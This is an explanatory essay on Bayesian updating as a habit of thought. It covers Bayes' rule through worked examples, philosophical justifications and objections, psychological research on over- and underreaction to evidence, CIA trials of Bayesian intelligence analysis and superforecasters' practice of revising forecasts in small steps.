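# Bayesian updating as a habit of mind, from Yudkowsky to superforecasters

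## What does updating by Bayes' rule mean, and why would anyone follow it?

Bayes' rule is a formula in probability theory for revising a belief in light of evidence. It calculates how probable a claim is now from how probable it seemed beforehand and how probable the evidence would be if the claim were true and if it were false. The rule is named after Thomas Bayes, an English minister whose essay on the subject was published after he died in 1761, and the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later brought it into scientific use. Statisticians apply it to data, but since the 2000s several writers have also taught it as a habit for ordinary thinking. They include Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on rationality and artificial intelligence (AI), the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, and the author Julia Galef. Their readers often say "I updated" where other people would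 say "I changed my mind", and the phrase is now common in arguments about AI.

Bayesian updating starts from the idea that a person holds a claim with some credence, a degree of belief expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, rather than simply accepting or rejecting it. The credence before a piece of evidence is the prior, the credence afterwards is the posterior, and the change from one to the other is an update.

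### The mammography problem

Yudkowsky's 2003 online essay *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayesian Reasoning* opens with a problem that psychologists had already given to doctors. Of the forty-year-old women who attend routine screening, 1% have breast cancer. A mammogram comes back positive for 80% of the women with cancer and 9.6% of those without it. If one of these women tests positive, how likely is she to have cancer?

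Most doctors answer between 70% and 80%, according to the abridged version, *An Intuitive Explanation of Bayes's Theorem*. The right answer is 7.8%. The easiest way to reach it is to use what psychologists call natural frequencies, counting women instead of multiplying percentages. Out of 10,000 women, 100 have cancer, and 80 of those test positive. Of the 9,900 without cancer, about 950 also test positive. So 80 of the 1,030 positive results come from women with cancer, or 7.8%. The test catches most cancers, but there are so many more women without cancer that most positive results are false.

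Bayes' rule is this count written for any claim H and any evidence E, where P(H | E) means the probability of H given E:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not H) × P(not H)]

With the screening numbers, the numerator is 0.80 × 0.01 = 0.008, the share of all women who have cancer and test positive. The denominator is 0.008 + 0.096 × 0.99 ≈ 0.103, the share of all women who test positive, whether or not they have cancer. The formula is mathematically beyond dispute because it follows from the definition of conditional probability in two lines of algebra.

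In the odds form of the rule, which is easier to use in one's head, the prior odds times the likelihood ratio equals the posterior odds. A prior of 1% means odds of 1:99. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false, here 80% over 9.6%, or about 8.3. The posterior odds are therefore 8.3:99, roughly 1 to 12, which is 7.8% again. The odds form separates the prior from the strength of the evidence. For a woman whose family history puts her prior at 10%, a positive result has the same likelihood ratio of 8.3, but her posterior is 48%. The odds form also shows why the 80% means little alone. If the test also flagged 80% of healthy women, the ratio would be 1 and a positive result would be no evidence.

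Each further piece of evidence multiplies the odds in the same way. Yudkowsky imagines two more tests, with likelihood ratios of 18 and 3.5. If all three tests come back positive, the odds go from 1:99 to 3,150:594, or a probability of 84%, and the order of the results doesn't matter. The multiplication is valid only if the tests err independently of one another, given whether the woman has cancer. A second radiologist reading the same X-ray would not supply another factor of 8.3, because whatever misled the first reader may well mislead the second. Someone who counts five news stories drawn from one press release as five pieces of evidence makes the same mistake.

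Likelihood ratios multiply, so their logarithms add, and evidence can be measured in bits. One bit is a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1, enough to double the odds. The positive mammogram provides about 3 bits, less than half of the 6.6 needed to get from 1:99 to even odds. Very improbable claims need more. In *How Much Evidence Does It Take?*, Yudkowsky (2007) used the example of a lottery ticket with odds of 1 to about 131 million. With 28 bits, those odds would become roughly 2 to 1, and 34 bits would leave less than a 1% chance of being wrong. Evidence compounds quickly, so even a long shot can become probable, but 5 bits are far too few to be sure of one.

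### From statistics to belief in general

The arithmetic was not new in 2003, but Yudkowsky added the claim that the formula is the standard for every belief, including beliefs with no survey or laboratory behind them. One of the essay's examples comes from an internet chat channel, where a participant expected biological warfare to kill 99.4% of humanity within ten years but ruled out 100% "Because I'm an optimist." Yudkowsky argues that the speaker would be an optimist whether or not such a war was going to kill everyone, so the likelihood ratio is about 1 and the optimism should not change anyone's credence. The same standard applies to the woman with the positive mammogram. Her credence that she has cancer should go to 7.8%, "no more, no less." She should not hold off revising it because the test is fallible, since the 9.6% false-positive rate is already in the calculation, and she should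 not assume the worst.

Yudkowsky treats scientific method as another special case of Bayes' rule. The philosopher Karl Popper had held that observations can refute a theory but never confirm it. A successful prediction usually has a modest likelihood ratio, because rival theories often predict the same thing, while a failed prediction can have an enormous one. If a theory gives some result a probability of 0.0001% and its rivals give it 1%, observing the result shifts the odds 10,000 to 1 against the theory. Refutation is therefore much stronger than confirmation, but both follow Bayes' rule. The sequel, *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation*, applies the same standard to how confident people say they are. Someone who is "98% sure" of each answer should be wrong about twice in a hundred questions of similar difficulty. Yudkowsky concedes there that not all Bayesian researchers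 share these wider conclusions.

The thesis concerns a standard, not a procedure. In a passage that the critical essay *The Credence Assumption* quotes, Yudkowsky contrasts older statisticians, who thought in terms of tools, with Bayesians, who think in terms of laws. In *When (Not) to Use Probabilities*, he does not always advise people to make up numbers and calculate with them, because the correct calculation is often too hard for people to do. *The Bayesian Mindset*, on the blog Cold Takes, makes the same distinction. It says the theorems behind the approach require people to act as if they had probabilities, which is a weaker demand than writing any down.

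### Conservation of expected evidence

One consequence of the rule is easy to prove and surprisingly demanding. Yudkowsky named it in the post *Conservation of Expected Evidence*: before the evidence arrives, the average of one's possible posteriors, weighted by their probabilities, must equal the prior. For the proof, split the cases in which H is true into those where E also occurs and those where it does not:

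P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E)

A joint probability is a conditional probability times the probability of the condition, so

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

The left side is the prior and the right side is the weighted average of the two posteriors.

The screening test illustrates this. A woman has a 10.3% chance of a positive result, which would raise her credence that she has cancer to 7.8%. She has an 89.7% chance of a negative result, which would lower it to 0.2%, since 20 of the 8,970 women with negative results have cancer. The weighted average is 0.8% plus 0.2%, or the 1% she began with. The small drop is much more likely than the large rise, so the two balance. Similarly, people who are confident in a theory should expect most of what they see to raise their confidence slightly, and a rare failed prediction to lower it a lot.

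Yudkowsky illustrates how people break the theorem with an example from Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and in 1631 described their accusers' reasoning. The accusers took an evil life as proof of a woman's guilt, but they also took a good life as proof, on the grounds that witches dissemble. They treated fear and calm in prison the same way. Two opposite observations can't both raise the probability of guilt, because the average of the posteriors, weighted by how likely each observation is, must equal the prior. So an accuser who counts a good life as evidence of witchcraft has to count an evil life as evidence against it.

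It follows that someone who can foresee a change of mind should make it now. A reader who expects to finish a book 80% convinced of its thesis, whichever arguments turn out to be in it, has no reason to stay at 50% until then. Some movements are still predictable. The woman awaiting her result can correctly bet that her credence will fall, but she cannot consistently expect it to fall on average. Researchers can therefore check the records of real forecasters for revisions that are predictable on average. The theorem covers only changes that come from evidence and Bayes' rule. A man who knows that by midnight he will be drunk and sure he can drive home safely should not adopt that confidence at six o'clock.

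### The case for obeying the rule

In the screening problem, the percentages are measured frequencies, and applying Bayes' rule is just counting. Suppose a forecaster's penalty is the square of the gap between the stated probability and the truth, scored as 1 for cancer and 0 for no cancer. Saying 7.8% for every woman who tests positive gives an average penalty of 0.07, compared with 0.25 for saying 50% and 0.59 for saying 80%. No other fixed answer has a lower average penalty than 7.8%. Without measured frequencies, a person can calculate the expected penalty only from their own credences. The argument then shows that Bayes' rule is the best plan according to those credences, but not that it will do well.

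Philosophers therefore turned to bets. A Dutch book is a set of bets that are each fair by a person's own credences but together guarantee a loss. In the simplest kind, the person's credences in a claim and its denial don't sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of someone who assigns 0.51 to each and so will pay $1.02 for two bets that together return exactly $1. The philosophers Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used Dutch books to argue that credences should obey the laws of probability.

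That argument concerns credences at a single moment, while the argument for updating needs bets spread over time. Talbott (2008), in *Supplement to Bayesian Epistemology*, gives an example with three bets that can be adapted to the mammogram. Suppose someone accepts all the screening figures but plans to believe that the chance of cancer is 50% after a positive test. Before the test, a bookmaker offers them two bets. In the first, they receive $7.76 and promise to pay $100 if the woman has cancer, but the bet is cancelled and the money returned if the test is negative. In the second, they pay $1.03 for a ticket that returns $10 if the test is positive. Both prices are fair by their present credences. If the test is positive, the bookmaker sells them a $100 bet on cancer for $50, which is fair by their new credence.

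| | Negative test | Positive test, cancer | Positive test, no cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 cancer bet, sold for $7.76 | $0 | −$92.24 | +$7.76 |
| $10 bet on a positive test, bought for $1.03 | −$1.03 | +$8.97 | +$8.97 |
| $100 cancer bet, bought for $50 | no bet | +$50.00 | −$50.00 |
| Total | −$1.03 | −$33.27 | −$33.27 |

The person has sold a bet for $7.76 and bought it back for $50. The small ticket's only purpose is to make them lose something after a negative test too. If they had planned to react too little and believe 3%, the bookmaker would have reversed the two cancer bets and still sold them a ticket on a positive test, but a smaller one that costs 52 cents and returns $5. Only a plan to move to 7.76% avoids a sure loss.

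This argument rests on several assumptions. The person must treat their credences as fair prices for both buying and selling bets, and must be willing to trade. They must also have a fixed plan that the bookmaker knows, since otherwise the bookmaker cannot tell which side of the early bets to take. Both parties must know in advance which results are possible, as they do with a mammogram but not in much of life. J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Diachronic Dutch Books and Evidential Import* (2019), argues that the theorems need substantial assumptions about what evidence a person might receive, and concludes that the arguments built on them are invalid. Another worry is that the method proves too much, since a similar set of bets can be made against anyone who does not defer to their own future opinions, and the drunk driver is right not to defer. Rachael Briggs proposed a test to separate the sound arguments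 of this type from the misleading ones, but *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test as too strict about cases of self-doubt.

The physicist Richard Cox gave an argument for Bayes' rule that doesn't involve money. He supposed that the plausibility of a claim is a single real number, that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on that of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. If different routes to the same conclusion must also agree, then, up to a change of scale, the numbers have to follow the laws of probability, which include Bayes' rule. The physicist E. T. Jaynes, on whom Yudkowsky draws heavily, built a theory of inference on this result and treated probability as an extension of logic to uncertain cases. Joseph Halpern later found a formal gap in Cox's proofs, and repaired versions need extra technical assumptions. Cox's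 larger assumption is that a single number can capture how plausible something is.

The arguments from bets and from axioms both support coherence, meaning that a person's credences are consistent with one another. The best-known objections start from the fact that a coherent person can still be badly wrong.

### Three objections and their replies

Bayes' rule shifts credence among the hypotheses a person has thought of, and the true one may not be among them. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi make this central to their critique in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010). They explain that some theorems show a Bayesian's credence converging on the truth, but the theorems assume that the truth had some credence to begin with. When it had none, credence gathers on whichever listed hypothesis fits the data best, even if it fits poorly.

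Updating by Bayes' rule can make someone confident in a false hypothesis if the true one is not among those considered. Suppose a person is sure that the chips in a bag are either 70% red or 30% red, when in fact they are 50% red. Each red chip drawn multiplies the odds on the mostly red bag by 7/3, and each blue chip divides them by 7/3. After 100 draws, a surplus of ten chips of one colour would be unremarkable, but it would move even odds to nearly 5,000 to 1 in favour of a false hypothesis. Further draws may swing the odds just as far the other way. The natural remedy is to reserve some credence for "something else", but the rule then requires the probability of these draws given "something else", which nobody knows.

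Defenders can point to Solomonoff induction, a theoretical ideal that spreads the prior over every hypothesis a computer program could express. Very little is then missing from the list, but no real computer can carry out the scheme. A better and more modest reply is that someone who reasons without numbers cannot favour an explanation that never occurred to them either, so the limitation applies to thinkers in general. Yudkowsky grants in his essay that nobody can survey all the alternatives to a theory. This reply seems right, but it does not remove a danger peculiar to the Bayesian, who comes away from the bag of chips with a precise figure of 99.98% and no warning that the list was wrong.

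Gelman and Shalizi's second complaint concerns how good statisticians deal with this. They use Bayesian methods themselves and reject only the idea that learning consists of reweighting hypotheses. In their own study of American voting, they began with a model in which richer people leaned Republican to the same degree in every state. When graphs showed that the fitted model did not match the survey data, they replaced it with one in which the effect of income varied by state, and so learned that rich and poor voters differ far more in Mississippi than in Connecticut. They never computed the probability that either model was true. The general procedure is to simulate data from the fitted model and look for systematic differences from the real data. Statisticians can use it to find that a model is wrong before anyone has a replacement, much as physicists around 1900 could tell that something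 was wrong with Newtonian physics before they had relativity or quantum mechanics. Gelman and Shalizi thus use Bayesian methods within an approach much like Popper's, whereas Yudkowsky treats Popper's approach as part of Bayesian reasoning.

Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, agrees that models need checking but argues that this doesn't require leaving the Bayesian framework. Kruschke fits a straight line to artificial data with a slight curve. A check of the kind Gelman and Shalizi describe, using one reasonable measure of curvature, gave a probability of 0.116, too high to reject the straight line. When Kruschke enlarged the model to allow a curve and updated as usual, the estimated curvature was clearly different from zero. Kruschke therefore recommends responding to a check by building a bigger model and using Bayes' rule to judge it. Morey,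 Romeijn and Rouder (2013), in *The humble Bayesian*, take a similar position, keeping Bayesian confirmation as the central method for people who also check their models. These replies narrow the dispute but don't settle it, because someone still has to notice the curve. Kruschke suggests that perception may itself be a form of Bayesian inference but does not insist on it.

The practical lesson outside statistics, which Yudkowsky also teaches, is to distrust the list of hypotheses when an observation is surprising under all of them. A person who went straight to reweighting the hypotheses would miss the problem. In a fable from *A Technical Explanation*, a teacher turns a metal plate round before physics students come in, so that the side next to a radiator is cooler. The students suggest convection and odd patterns in the metal, but none writes that the result seems impossible.

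Richard Ngo, a writer on AI and epistemology, objects to a more basic assumption, that beliefs can be simply true or false. *Why I'm not a Bayesian* (Ngo, 2024) gives the example of the claim that a grocery store is 500 metres away, which is roughly but not exactly true. The same applies to "the Earth is a sphere" and to every scientific theory now in use. Giving such a claim a credence of 0.9 leaves it unclear what one is 90% sure of. Ngo instead treats models as the unit of thought, since a model can be nearer to the truth or further from it, and argues that most intellectual work consists of building them. If every doctorate in fundamental physics had supplied even one bit of usable evidence on how to unify quantum theory and gravity, Ngo argues, physicists would have solved the problem many times over. On this view, Bayes' rule is a special case, suited to situations where all the relevant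 hypotheses are already known and one of them is exactly true.

The most prominent reply on the forum LessWrong came from John Wentworth, a researcher in AI alignment. Wentworth agreed that people think in large models but denied that degrees of truth help. He argued that the error in "500 metres" is measured in metres, not in units of truth, and that a Bayesian can treat what a speaker meant as one more unknown and assign credences to it. Ngo answered with the example of a friend who says that humanity will be extinct in 100 years. If the friend never considered whether humanity includes people who have uploaded their minds to computers or who lie frozen awaiting revival, there may be no fact about what the friend meant. Wentworth replied that a Bayesian's model may contain an unknown that stays uncertain even when every physical fact is known.

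That defence keeps the mathematics intact but makes it somewhat less useful as a habit, because nobody can score a credence in a claim whose meaning can't be settled. Ngo conceded that most formal theories of partial truth seem useless, and offers no rival formula. Both sides accept credences for bets and prediction markets, where people decide in advance what will count as the claim coming true.

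## Do people revise their beliefs as the rule says, and can they be taught to?

Psychologists have been comparing human judgement with Bayes' rule since the 1960s. Their experiments mostly avoid the objections of Gelman, Shalizi and Ngo, because the experimenter chooses the hypotheses, makes exactly one true and can work out the correct posterior. Two famous results seem to conflict. Ward Edwards found that people change their minds too little, while Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found that one new piece of evidence can make people disregard what they already knew.

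### Chips and taxis

Edwards used bags of poker chips. Suppose one bag is 70% red and another is 30% red, and someone picks a bag by tossing a coin. They draw twelve chips from it, replacing each before drawing the next, and get eight red and four blue. As in the earlier example with chips, only the surplus of one colour matters, and four extra red chips give odds of (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1, on the mostly red bag. The correct credence is 97%, but people typically answered between 70% and 80%. Edwards called this conservatism in *Conservatism in human information processing* (2013, first published in 1968). People's opinions changed in an orderly way, usually in proportion to the Bayesian answer, but by too little. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, had already found that the shortfall did not depend on the prior or the amount of data, but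 shrank when each chip carried less information.

In Kahneman and Tversky's best-known problem, a cab hits someone at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and tests show that this witness identifies either colour correctly 80% of the time. Out of 100 cabs, the witness would call 12 of the 15 blue ones blue, but would also call 17 of the 85 green ones blue. The chance that the cab was blue is therefore 12 in 29, or 41%. Many people say 80%, which is the witness's reliability. They neglect the base rate, as doctors do with the mammogram. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 23 to raise the probability from 15% to 80%, but the witness's report has a ratio of 4.

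The two findings are easier to compare in an equation that the economist David Grether used in 1980:

log posterior odds = α × log prior odds + γ × log likelihood ratio

Bayes' rule sets both α and γ to 1. Conservatism is a γ below 1, and base-rate neglect is an α below 1. Edwards's task could not reveal base-rate neglect because both bags were equally likely at the start, which makes the log prior odds zero, so α makes no difference. Someone who answers 80% in the taxi problem behaves as if α were 0 and γ were 1. The same person can therefore make both errors, and the classic results do not contradict each other. But they leave open whether people always give new evidence too little weight. Economists had reason to doubt that people do, since asset prices often swing more than the news seems to justify.

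### Weak evidence and strong evidence

Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, noticed that laboratory studies had mostly used strong evidence. In the literature they drew on, no experiment with a single draw and two bags of mirrored proportions had used a signal that was right less than 60% of the time. They recruited 500 people online and described two decks of cards to them, one with more spades than diamonds and the other with the proportions reversed. A computer picked a deck at random and showed one card from it, and the participant stated the probability that the card had come from each deck. They varied the mix of suits to produce signals of 16 strengths, from barely better than a coin toss to right about 95% of the time. They used decks of 337 or 1,665 cards so that participants couldn't rely on round numbers.

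Nearly everyone moved in the right direction, and on average people moved further for stronger signals. But they did not distinguish enough between weak and strong. They treated the weakest signals as more than twice as strong as they were, and the strongest as about two-thirds as strong. If strength means the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the fitted curve is

perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76

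A card that is right 55% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 55/45 and a strength of 0.20. The curve turns this into 0.26, so people treat the card as if it were right about 56.5% of the time. A card that is right 90% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 9 and a strength of 2.20. The curve reduces this to 1.60, so people treat the card as if it were right 83% of the time. People overreact to signals that are right less than about 64% of the time and underreact to signals that are right more often.

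Augenblick and colleagues explain this with a simple model. People can easily see which way a piece of news points but can only guess how strong it is. Knowing that the guess is rough, they shift it towards a middling value, which is too high for weak evidence and too low for strong evidence. If so, people with rougher guesses should show the pattern more clearly. The pattern was stronger in participants whose answers were erratic, in those who scored badly on a test of reflective thinking, and in the early rounds before people had practised.

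The curve explains only part of Edwards's result. If the twelve chips were a single signal, extrapolating the curve slightly would give a credence of about 90%, which is below the correct 97% but well above the 70% to 80% that people usually give. The card experiment suggests a reason for some of the remaining gap, because participants reacted less to several cards than to one card of the same total strength. The curve doesn't explain the taxi problem at all. A report from a witness who is right 80% of the time is a fairly strong signal, so someone who used the base rate properly and followed the curve would say 35%, which is less than the correct 41%, and base-rate neglect is still needed to explain the answer of 80%.

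In a follow-up with another 500 people, the economists varied the prior and found only mild neglect of it, with an estimated α of 0.94. The neglect appeared with strong signals but not with weak ones. Participants could see the prior in the number of decks on offer, whereas readers of the taxi problem get only a percentage. Augenblick and colleagues suspect that priors people have merely been told may work differently from ones they hold through experience.

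Tasks with 337 cards are very different from ordinary judgement, so the economists also asked 500 basketball fans to estimate a team's chance of winning after each made or missed shot. A first-quarter basket is weak evidence of who will win, and one late in the fourth quarter is much stronger. The fans gave first-quarter events about 1.6 times the weight implied by a calculator built on past games, and fourth-quarter events less than two-thirds of it.

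Researchers have tested betting and financial markets, where nobody knows the correct posterior, by using a consequence of the conservation of expected evidence. If p is a credence, its uncertainty can be measured as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at certainty. If the average posterior equals the prior, the average squared change in p must equal the average fall in p(1 − p), because both equal the average of the squared posterior minus the square of the prior. A Bayesian's credence can go from 50% to 60% and back, which leaves uncertainty where it started, but this can't be the usual pattern. More movement than the fall in uncertainty suggests overreaction, and less suggests underreaction.

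The betting data covered about 260,000 sporting events in five sports. In every sport the odds moved too much early in the game, when news was weak, and too little at some later stage, when it was strong. In basketball the switch came around the end of the third quarter, close to where the fans had switched. The probabilities implied by options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much until roughly ten trading days before the options expired, and too little after that. Prices are weaker evidence than the card experiments, since they combine many traders' beliefs with their attitudes to risk, and base-rate neglect can also produce excess movement. Still, correcting the option prices for risk in various ways made little difference, and unrelated causes would be unlikely to produce the same reversal in all these places.

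Whether people update too little or too much depends on the task as well as the strength of the evidence. *The Inference-Forecast Gap in Belief Updating* (Fan, Liang and Peng, 2024) found that, given the same information, people underreacted when inferring a hidden state of affairs and overreacted when forecasting an outcome. For example, someone might be slow to conclude from good results that a company is well run, yet expect too much of its next results. *Over- and Underreaction to Information* (Ba, Bohren and Imas, 2024) links overreaction to complex settings as well as noisy signals. So neither "update more" nor "update less" is good general advice. To correct their own habits, people first have to judge how strong the evidence is, which they find hard.

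### Counts instead of percentages

Most research on teaching Bayesian reasoning has focused on base-rate neglect. The leading method replaces percentages with natural frequencies, which are counts made by dividing up a single group, as in the tally of 100 cabs above. The counts of 12 and 17 already reflect the base rate, so the answer is simply 12 / (12 + 17). Whole numbers can still leave out the base rate if they come from separate groups. If a problem says that the witness calls 80 of 100 blue cabs and 20 of 100 green cabs blue, the two groups are the same size, and the reader must still account for blue cabs being rare.

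The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage published the founding experiments in 1995, and a 2023 review, *The Use of Visualizations to Improve Bayesian Reasoning*, reports their overall results. *Natural frequencies facilitate diagnostic inferences of managers* repeated the comparison with business managers, and *Natural frequencies improve Bayesian reasoning in simple and complex inference tasks* repeated it with medical students. A 2021 trial, *Natural frequency trees improve diagnostic efficiency in Bayesian reasoning*, also gave some participants a tree diagram instead of the text. *When, Why, and for Whom Are Natural Frequency Formats Most Effective?* (McDowell and Jacobs, 2016) combined twenty years of such studies in a meta-analysis, and *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) gives the average rates from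 that meta-analysis.

| Share of correct answers | Percentages | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1995 | 22% | 48% |
| Managers | 20% | 39% |
| Medical students | 7% | 45% |
| 2021 trial, text | 6% | 42% |
| 2021 trial, tree diagram | 22% | 60% |
| Meta-analysis | 4% | 24% |

The format helps in every row, and few interventions in the psychology of reasoning have such a consistent record. Yet in the average study three-quarters of people still get the answer wrong, even though they have all the numbers and need only add and divide. Weber and colleagues found that many of the people who go wrong convert the counts back into probabilities and then fail at the harder calculation. The researchers compare this to the way people stick with a familiar method when an easier one is available.

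Psychologists disagree about why counts help. Gigerenzer and Hoffrage proposed that the mind handles tallies easily because humans met events one at a time and kept rough tallies long before anyone invented percentages. In *Ecological rationality or nested sets?*, Sirota, Juanchich and Hagmayer contrast this with a rival account, in which counts make it clear which group is part of which and people then work out the answer by deliberate reasoning. If the benefit came from an automatic faculty, it should not depend much on a person's skill with numbers. Chapman and Liu (2009), in *Numeracy, frequency, and Bayesian reasoning*, tested 342 college students and found that counts helped mainly the highly numerate. That favours the deliberate-reasoning account, though it may mean only that everyone needs some arithmetic to finish the problem.

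Neither account neatly explains the experiments in *Interactivity Fosters Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction*. People who could handle a pack of cards showing the problem's information reasoned better without any training, even when the problem gave the probability of a single event rather than counts. Making all the groups and subgroups explicit in the pack did not fully explain the improvement.

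Evidence seldom comes as counts, so for a habit of mind it matters more whether people can learn to convert percentages into counts themselves. Peter Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer tested this in *Teaching Bayesian Reasoning in Less Than Two Hours* (2001). They taught some people to make this conversion and others to put the percentages into Bayes' formula. Both groups could apply their lesson to new problems, but those who had learned to use counts did better immediately and kept the skill for longer. Those problems included the percentages, however. A person wondering whether a government will fall can imagine 1,000 similar governments but has to guess the numbers, and using counts helps with the arithmetic without making the guesses more accurate.

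### Trials with intelligence analysts

The US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) tried Bayesian methods on this kind of question, drawing on research on conservatism that included a University of Michigan experiment. *A Theorem for Prediction*, by the CIA analyst Jack Zlotnick, describes the experiment. Students read reports bearing on five possible wars and on peace, and judged how much more likely each report would be under each war than under peace. When their own ratios multiplied out to odds of 19 to 1 for a war, they typically stated odds of 2 to 1, or 67% instead of 95%. They seemed able to assess each report but not to combine their assessments. Zlotnick and others therefore tried having analysts supply only the likelihood ratios and a machine multiply them.

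In 1967 the agency replayed the months before the Cuban missile crisis, starting in January 1962 with odds of 10 to 1 against the Soviet Union's shipping strategic missiles to Cuba and working through the evidence analysts had at the time. One report said that a Cuban, perhaps Che Guevara, had called NATO's bases a belt around the Soviet Union and said that in September Cuba would be its buckle. The agency gave the report a likelihood ratio of 1.5 to 1 in favour of missiles and a reliability of only 50%. By mid-September the odds against missiles had fallen to 3 to 1, which was consistent with the official estimate of the time, and by the end of the first week of October they were even. American aircraft photographed the missiles the following week. The result is suggestive, but the people who chose the ratios in 1967 already knew that the missiles had been there. Zlotnick also found that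 the huge volume of reports contained few separate items of evidence, so the final odds depended heavily on the starting guess.

In *The Sino-Soviet Border Dispute*, Fisk describes a trial that avoided hindsight by following events as they happened. On 30 August 1969, six analysts put the chance of a Soviet attack on China during September at anything from 20% to 85%. Each week they revised that figure by intuition. They also drew up a shared list of events, such as the absence of any call-up of Soviet reservists, and judged how probable each event would be if an attack were coming and if it were not. Bayes' rule turned these judgements into a second figure, which for five of the six stayed below the intuitive one throughout. No attack came, so the Bayesian figures were better for those five, but all six analysts were judging the same event, and any method that gave lower chances of an attack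 would have done better. Fisk does not claim that the method forecasts better. He valued it as an "accounting system" for disagreements because it let colleagues see exactly where analysts differed. For example, one analyst treated the Soviet premier's visit to Peking as irrelevant, while another thought it a strong sign against war.

From 1974 to 1976 the agency used the method in regular reports, including a series on the Middle East that Schweitzer recounts in *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*. In a worked example, an analyst starts with a 10% chance that Israel is planning to attack Syria. Israel's finance minister then says that the economy is one of war and scarcity. The analyst thinks such a remark is 99% likely if an attack is planned and 80% likely if not, which raises the chance to 12%. The calculated figures moved away from the middle earlier than analysts' intuitions did, and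 most analysts later agreed with the figures. Some analysts rigged their ratings when they disliked where their line on the chart was heading, until the organisers stopped putting names on the lines. Schweitzer concedes that the method's predictive value remained unknown because no hostilities broke out, as the reports had predicted.

In *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, Zlotnick had already explained why this was likely. Warning is meant to catch rare surprises, but most weeks bring none, and nobody can choose in advance the cases that will surprise them. Only many trials would contain enough surprises to compare methods fairly. He also listed difficulties that no formula removes. A Soviet assurance given in January is weaker evidence of Soviet policy in February. President Kennedy's warnings against putting missiles in Cuba were meant to change Soviet plans, so an analyst who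 read them only as evidence of those plans would raise the odds on missiles when perhaps they should fall. And an analyst who thinks missiles in Cuba implausible will distrust refugees who report seeing them, so the prior affects how the analyst judges the evidence that should test it.

Letting a machine do the multiplication corrects people's timidity in combining evidence, but the card experiments point to a further risk, that it also compounds their errors about each item. Suppose ten independent items point the same way, each as strong as a 55% signal. Together they justify moving from even odds to 88%. If analysts overrate each item as the card players did, the machine will report 93%. The exaggeration grows with still weaker items, and much of the evidence that reached the analysts was weak.

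In *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* (2015), David Mandel, a psychologist who works with the Canadian defence research agency, gave 43 analysts Bayesian problems before and just after a short lesson in laying out the information. After the lesson, their probabilities were more consistent with one another and closer to Bayes' rule. This is good evidence that analysts can learn to solve such problems, but not that the lesson lasts or improves their forecasts. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Christopher Karvetski and Mandeep Dhami tested the Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, a technique that intelligence agencies recommend, in which analysts check each piece of evidence against several explanations. Analysts trained in it were slightly less accurate on a probability task than untrained colleagues.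 Adjusting the analysts' probabilities so that they summed to 1, and then averaging them across people, cut the error by 61%.

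## Do good forecasters change their minds in small steps?

The CIA's trials covered too few surprises to show which way of revising a forecast works best. The psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers collected far more outcomes in the Good Judgment Project, which won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. Thousands of volunteers estimated the probabilities of geopolitical events, and each season the project called the most accurate 2% of them superforecasters. In their 2015 book *Superforecasting*, Tetlock and Dan Gardner used the project's findings to give advice on forecasting, including how to revise a forecast.

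### The advice

The fourth of Tetlock and Gardner's *Ten Commandments for Aspiring Superforecasters* is to balance underreaction against overreaction. They say the best forecasters often move from 40% to 35%, or from 60% to 65%. Either step implies evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 1.24, or less than a third of a bit. Tetlock and Gardner add that superforecasters "also know how to jump" when the evidence is strong.

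Small steps are worth making only if a forecaster can tell 60% from 65%. Mellers tested this by rounding people's forecasts and scoring them again. Superforecasters lost accuracy when she rounded to the nearest 5 percentage points, while ordinary forecasters lost little even at the nearest 20, according to a passage of the book quoted in Slate Star Codex's *List Of Passages I Highlighted In My Copy Of "Superforecasting"*. A correction in AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* puts the superforecasters' figure at 10 points.

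Few superforecasters seem to calculate these steps with Bayes' formula. According to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*, the book has one example of a forecaster who does, while many others read the news and adjust their forecasts by as much as it seems to justify. AI Impacts, drawing on the same book, says that superforecasters often calculate explicitly, but one example is weak evidence for that.

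Julia Galef supports the same habit on emotional grounds in *The Scout Mindset* (2021), which contrasts soldiers, who defend their beliefs, with scouts, who want an accurate map. She argues that people who revise their opinions a little at a time find it easier to stay open to contrary evidence. She also recommends that they talk of "updating" instead of confessing to an error. She describes an update as "routine" and "low-key", a way to make a belief more current without implying that the old version was a failure.

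In his Astral Codex Ten review of the book, Scott Alexander mostly picks out examples of large reversals. The scientist Bethany Brookshire complained online that men addressed her as "Ms." and women as "Dr." When the post went viral, she checked hundreds of old emails, found that men were more likely to call her "Dr.", and published a correction. Jerry Taylor, a professional climate sceptic, began to doubt his position during a debate, looked into it afterwards and became an environmental activist. Both followed the evidence, but not in small steps, and hundreds of emails are strong enough evidence to justify a large change.

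Alexander also says that going from 90% to 70% is no more wrong or embarrassing than going from 60% to 40%, but the two revisions require different amounts of evidence. Both are 20 points, yet the first needs a likelihood ratio of 3.9 against the claim and the second only 2.25. The size of a revision in percentage points is therefore a rough guide to how strongly someone has reacted, and it is less reliable near 0 and 100%.

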